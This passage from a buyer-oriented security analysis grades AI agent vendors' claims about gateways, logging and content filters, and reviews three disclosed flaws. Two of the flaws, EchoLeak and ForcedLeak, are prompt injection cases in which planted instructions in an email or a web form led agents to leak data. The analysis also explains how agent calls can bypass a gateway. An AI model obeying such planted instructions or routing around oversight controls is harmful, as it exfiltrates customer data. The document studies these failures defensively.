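The first two are easy to state, but they are missing from the page where a buyer might look for them. In June 2026, AWS's *Limitations* covered matters such as the maximum policy size (10 KB) and the lack of regular expressions, which match patterns in text. It didn't mention that calls can bypass the gateway. A buyer would have to infer that from the word "through" in the main description.

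AWS has better evidence for part of the claim. Its proofs and random tests of Cedar indicate that the engine correctly allows or denies the calls it receives, but they don't show that it receives every call. In Jinno's hands-on test, the gateway blocked requests as described, but Jinno was testing content filters and didn't try to bypass the gateway.

The promise that agents won't slow down has less support. AWS explains that checking ordinary Cedar rules takes little time because the language has no loops, but none of these pages gives a measured delay. Rules that call a content filter take longer.

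The grade for the interception claim is Bounded. The claim that every tool call is intercepted doesn't hold as worded, but it is plausible and well explained for calls that go through the gateway.

A company can check its own deployment by comparing the gateway's log with the records of the systems the agent acts on. If the payment system lists 100 payments by the invoice agent last month and the gateway's log has verdicts for only 94 of them, the other six bypassed the gateway. An auditor who looked only at the gateway's log would see 94 correct verdicts and no sign of a problem.

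### Seven claims compared

In the launch post, AWS also says that Grupo Elfa, a Brazilian distributor, uses AgentCore's monitoring to help it achieve "100 percent traceability of agent decisions and interactions". This claim is much harder to check. AWS explains elsewhere how its tracing works, but not how this figure was measured, over what period or for how many agents. Customers have to turn on detailed tracing and can choose to keep only a sample, so another company shouldn't expect the same result by default.

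The table adds one claim each from Google, Salesforce and OpenAI, paraphrased from evidence discussed in earlier sections. Each of these three grades is a minimum because it rests on one or two documents. A relevant test or statement of limits found by a buyer would justify a higher grade.

| Vendor and claim | Restated as a trust property | Date of evidence | Grade | Does the wording hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
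| Microsoft: agents get the same protections as users and workloads | Any Entra protection for a person or program also works for an agent | Undated, copies from June and September 2026 | Bounded | No |
| Microsoft: Entra logs all agent authentication and activity | Every action by an agent has a record | Undated, copies from June and September 2026 | Bounded | No, because API keys bypass Entra |
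| Amazon: the policy feature intercepts every tool call | No call reaches a tool without a verdict | 2 December 2025 to 27 November 2026 | Bounded | Only for calls through the gateway |
| Amazon: a customer achieved 100% traceability | An investigator can trace any decision by that customer's agents | December 2025 | Asserted | Unknown |
| Google: Model Armor screens prompts and responses for prompt injection | No prompt or response skips the filter | 2025 | At least Described | Unknown for an agent's tool results |
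| Salesforce: the same data access rules apply to people, programs and agents | An agent can't read a field that its permissions exclude | 26 May 2026 | At least Bounded | Plausible for Salesforce's own data |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 resists planted instructions | The model doesn't obey instructions in tool results | 2026 | Tested, for the model only | Mostly, since about one attack in 27 succeeded |

OpenAI's claim has the highest grade, but its platform isn't necessarily the safest of the five. OpenAI published a model's failure rate, which is easier to measure than whether a company has closed every route around a gateway.

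Salesforce's grade is based on its statement that checks on outside systems apply only where the customer has configured them. Google's evidence lacks a test of Model Armor on planted instructions.

### Three disclosed flaws

Security researchers sometimes provide the outside evidence that vendors' documents lack. Between June 2025 and January 2026, researchers disclosed three flaws in products from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow.

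| | EchoLeak | ForcedLeak | CVE-2025-12420 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Salesforce Agentforce | ServiceNow's AI agents and chat interface |
| Discoverer | Aim Labs | Noma Security | AppOmni |
| Disclosure | June 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| Main properties that failed | Content screening and containment | Content screening and containment | Attribution |
| Who had to act | Microsoft | Salesforce, and customers who needed to approve outside addresses | ServiceNow, and customers who host the software themselves |

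EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that could let an outsider extract internal data by emailing hidden instructions to an employee. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, it could leak the data without the employee clicking anything. The email got past Microsoft's prompt injection filter, and the data left by a route that Microsoft's restrictions permitted. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its service and said it knew of no affected customers.

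The failure of containment matters more than the missed email, because containment is supposed to limit the damage when a filter misses an attack.

ForcedLeak worked in a similar way. An outsider could put instructions in a public form for sales enquiries, and an agent that later read the enquiry could send customer records to an outside address. Salesforce had a list of trusted addresses, but it included an expired domain, which Noma bought for about $5.

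The list returned the same result every time, but the result was wrong because the domain had changed hands. This shows that companies need to maintain deterministic controls as well as install them. Salesforce recovered the domain and, from 8 September 2025, enforced a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output.

This flaw doesn't contradict the Salesforce claim in the table. The agent had permission to read the customer records, and rules about which fields an agent may read don't control where it sends the data.

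CVE-2025-12420 let an outsider who knew an employee's email address pose as that employee to ServiceNow's software, without a password or a second sign-in step. The outsider could then use the company's agents with the employee's permissions, without having to trick a model. The platform would have attributed the agents' actions to the employee. ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October 2025, about ten weeks before the public disclosure, and provided updates for customers who run their own.

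A flaw like this shows that a property failed in the affected versions. After a fix, the buyer needs new evidence, because neither the old failure nor the vendor's announcement shows whether the property holds now. The buyer can ask whether the fix blocked one attack or added a general limit. Salesforce added a general limit by enforcing a list of addresses, but Microsoft published little about how it changed Copilot.

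The number of disclosed flaws is a poor way to rank vendors, because researchers concentrate on widely used products and some vendors publish more than others. A small platform may have no disclosed flaws because nobody has examined it.

### What vendors can say in reply

Some of the evidence for vendors' claims isn't public. Vendors often require customers to sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing audit reports and summaries of penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack the product. They also have a reason to keep some results private, since a list of attacks that a filter misses would help attackers. A claim with no public evidence may therefore still have good support.

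That can justify withholding a test but not leaving out a condition. AWS could have added "through the gateway" to its December notice without helping an attacker, and its launch post did include the condition.

Vendors can also point out that many of the limits depend on the customer. AWS can't force a company's developers to send every call through a gateway, and Microsoft can't make an outside service stop accepting API keys. Documents that explain these duties describe a shared arrangement rather than a product defect. This is a fair defence of the technical pages, but it makes words such as "every", "all" and "ensuring" harder to justify in marketing, because the vendor is promising a result it doesn't control.

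Flaws of the same kind that keep appearing after separate fixes are better evidence of a weak design than a single patched flaw. ServiceNow's patched flaw, for example, was in how its software linked a chat user to an account. It doesn't show that companies shouldn't let agents use employees' permissions.

The grades measure only published support, so a good control with poor documentation gets a low grade, and a vendor could earn a higher one by publishing an easy test. The grades also go out of date quickly. Many of the Microsoft and AWS pages are undated, and Microsoft's description of agents' user accounts changed within a month. Buyers should save a copy of each page they rely on.

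### Documents to ask for

A buyer can ask for the missing evidence before signing a contract, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. Each request should be specific enough that the vendor can't answer it with a general security brochure.

| Document | What it should settle |
|---|---|
| A coverage table for each control | Which kinds of agent, tool and sign-in it covers, and which features are in preview |
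| A diagram of every route from an agent to a tool | Which routes avoid the gateway, and who has to close them |
| A list of default settings | What works on the first day, and what the customer must turn on or license |
| The full audit report | Whether the agent platform is in scope, and which controls the customer must operate |
| A summary of the latest penetration test | Which version the testers attacked, whether they tried planted instructions, and what remains unfixed |
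| Content filter results | Missed attacks and false alarms on tool results, with the threshold used |
| Sample records of an allowed call and a refused one | Whether they identify the person, the agent, the rule and the result |
| Security notices from the past two years | Which properties failed, how long each fix took, and what customers had to do |
| A retention schedule | How long each component keeps data, including backups |

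The coverage table is probably the most useful, because it would have shown the gap in Microsoft's claim. For the invoice agent, the buyer could ask Microsoft to fill in one row for each way the agent gets access: with its own identity, through its user account, and on behalf of Maria. An empty cell would show where the buyer needs to add its own control.

The buyer should also send the vendor its restatement of the property and ask for written confirmation. For AgentCore, the restatement might be, "In ENFORCE mode, no call through the gateway reaches a tool unless a rule permits it." AWS could probably agree to that, since its documentation describes the feature this way. If a vendor will agree only to a narrower statement, the buyer should plan around that statement and ask for a contract that includes it and requires the vendor to give notice before the control changes.
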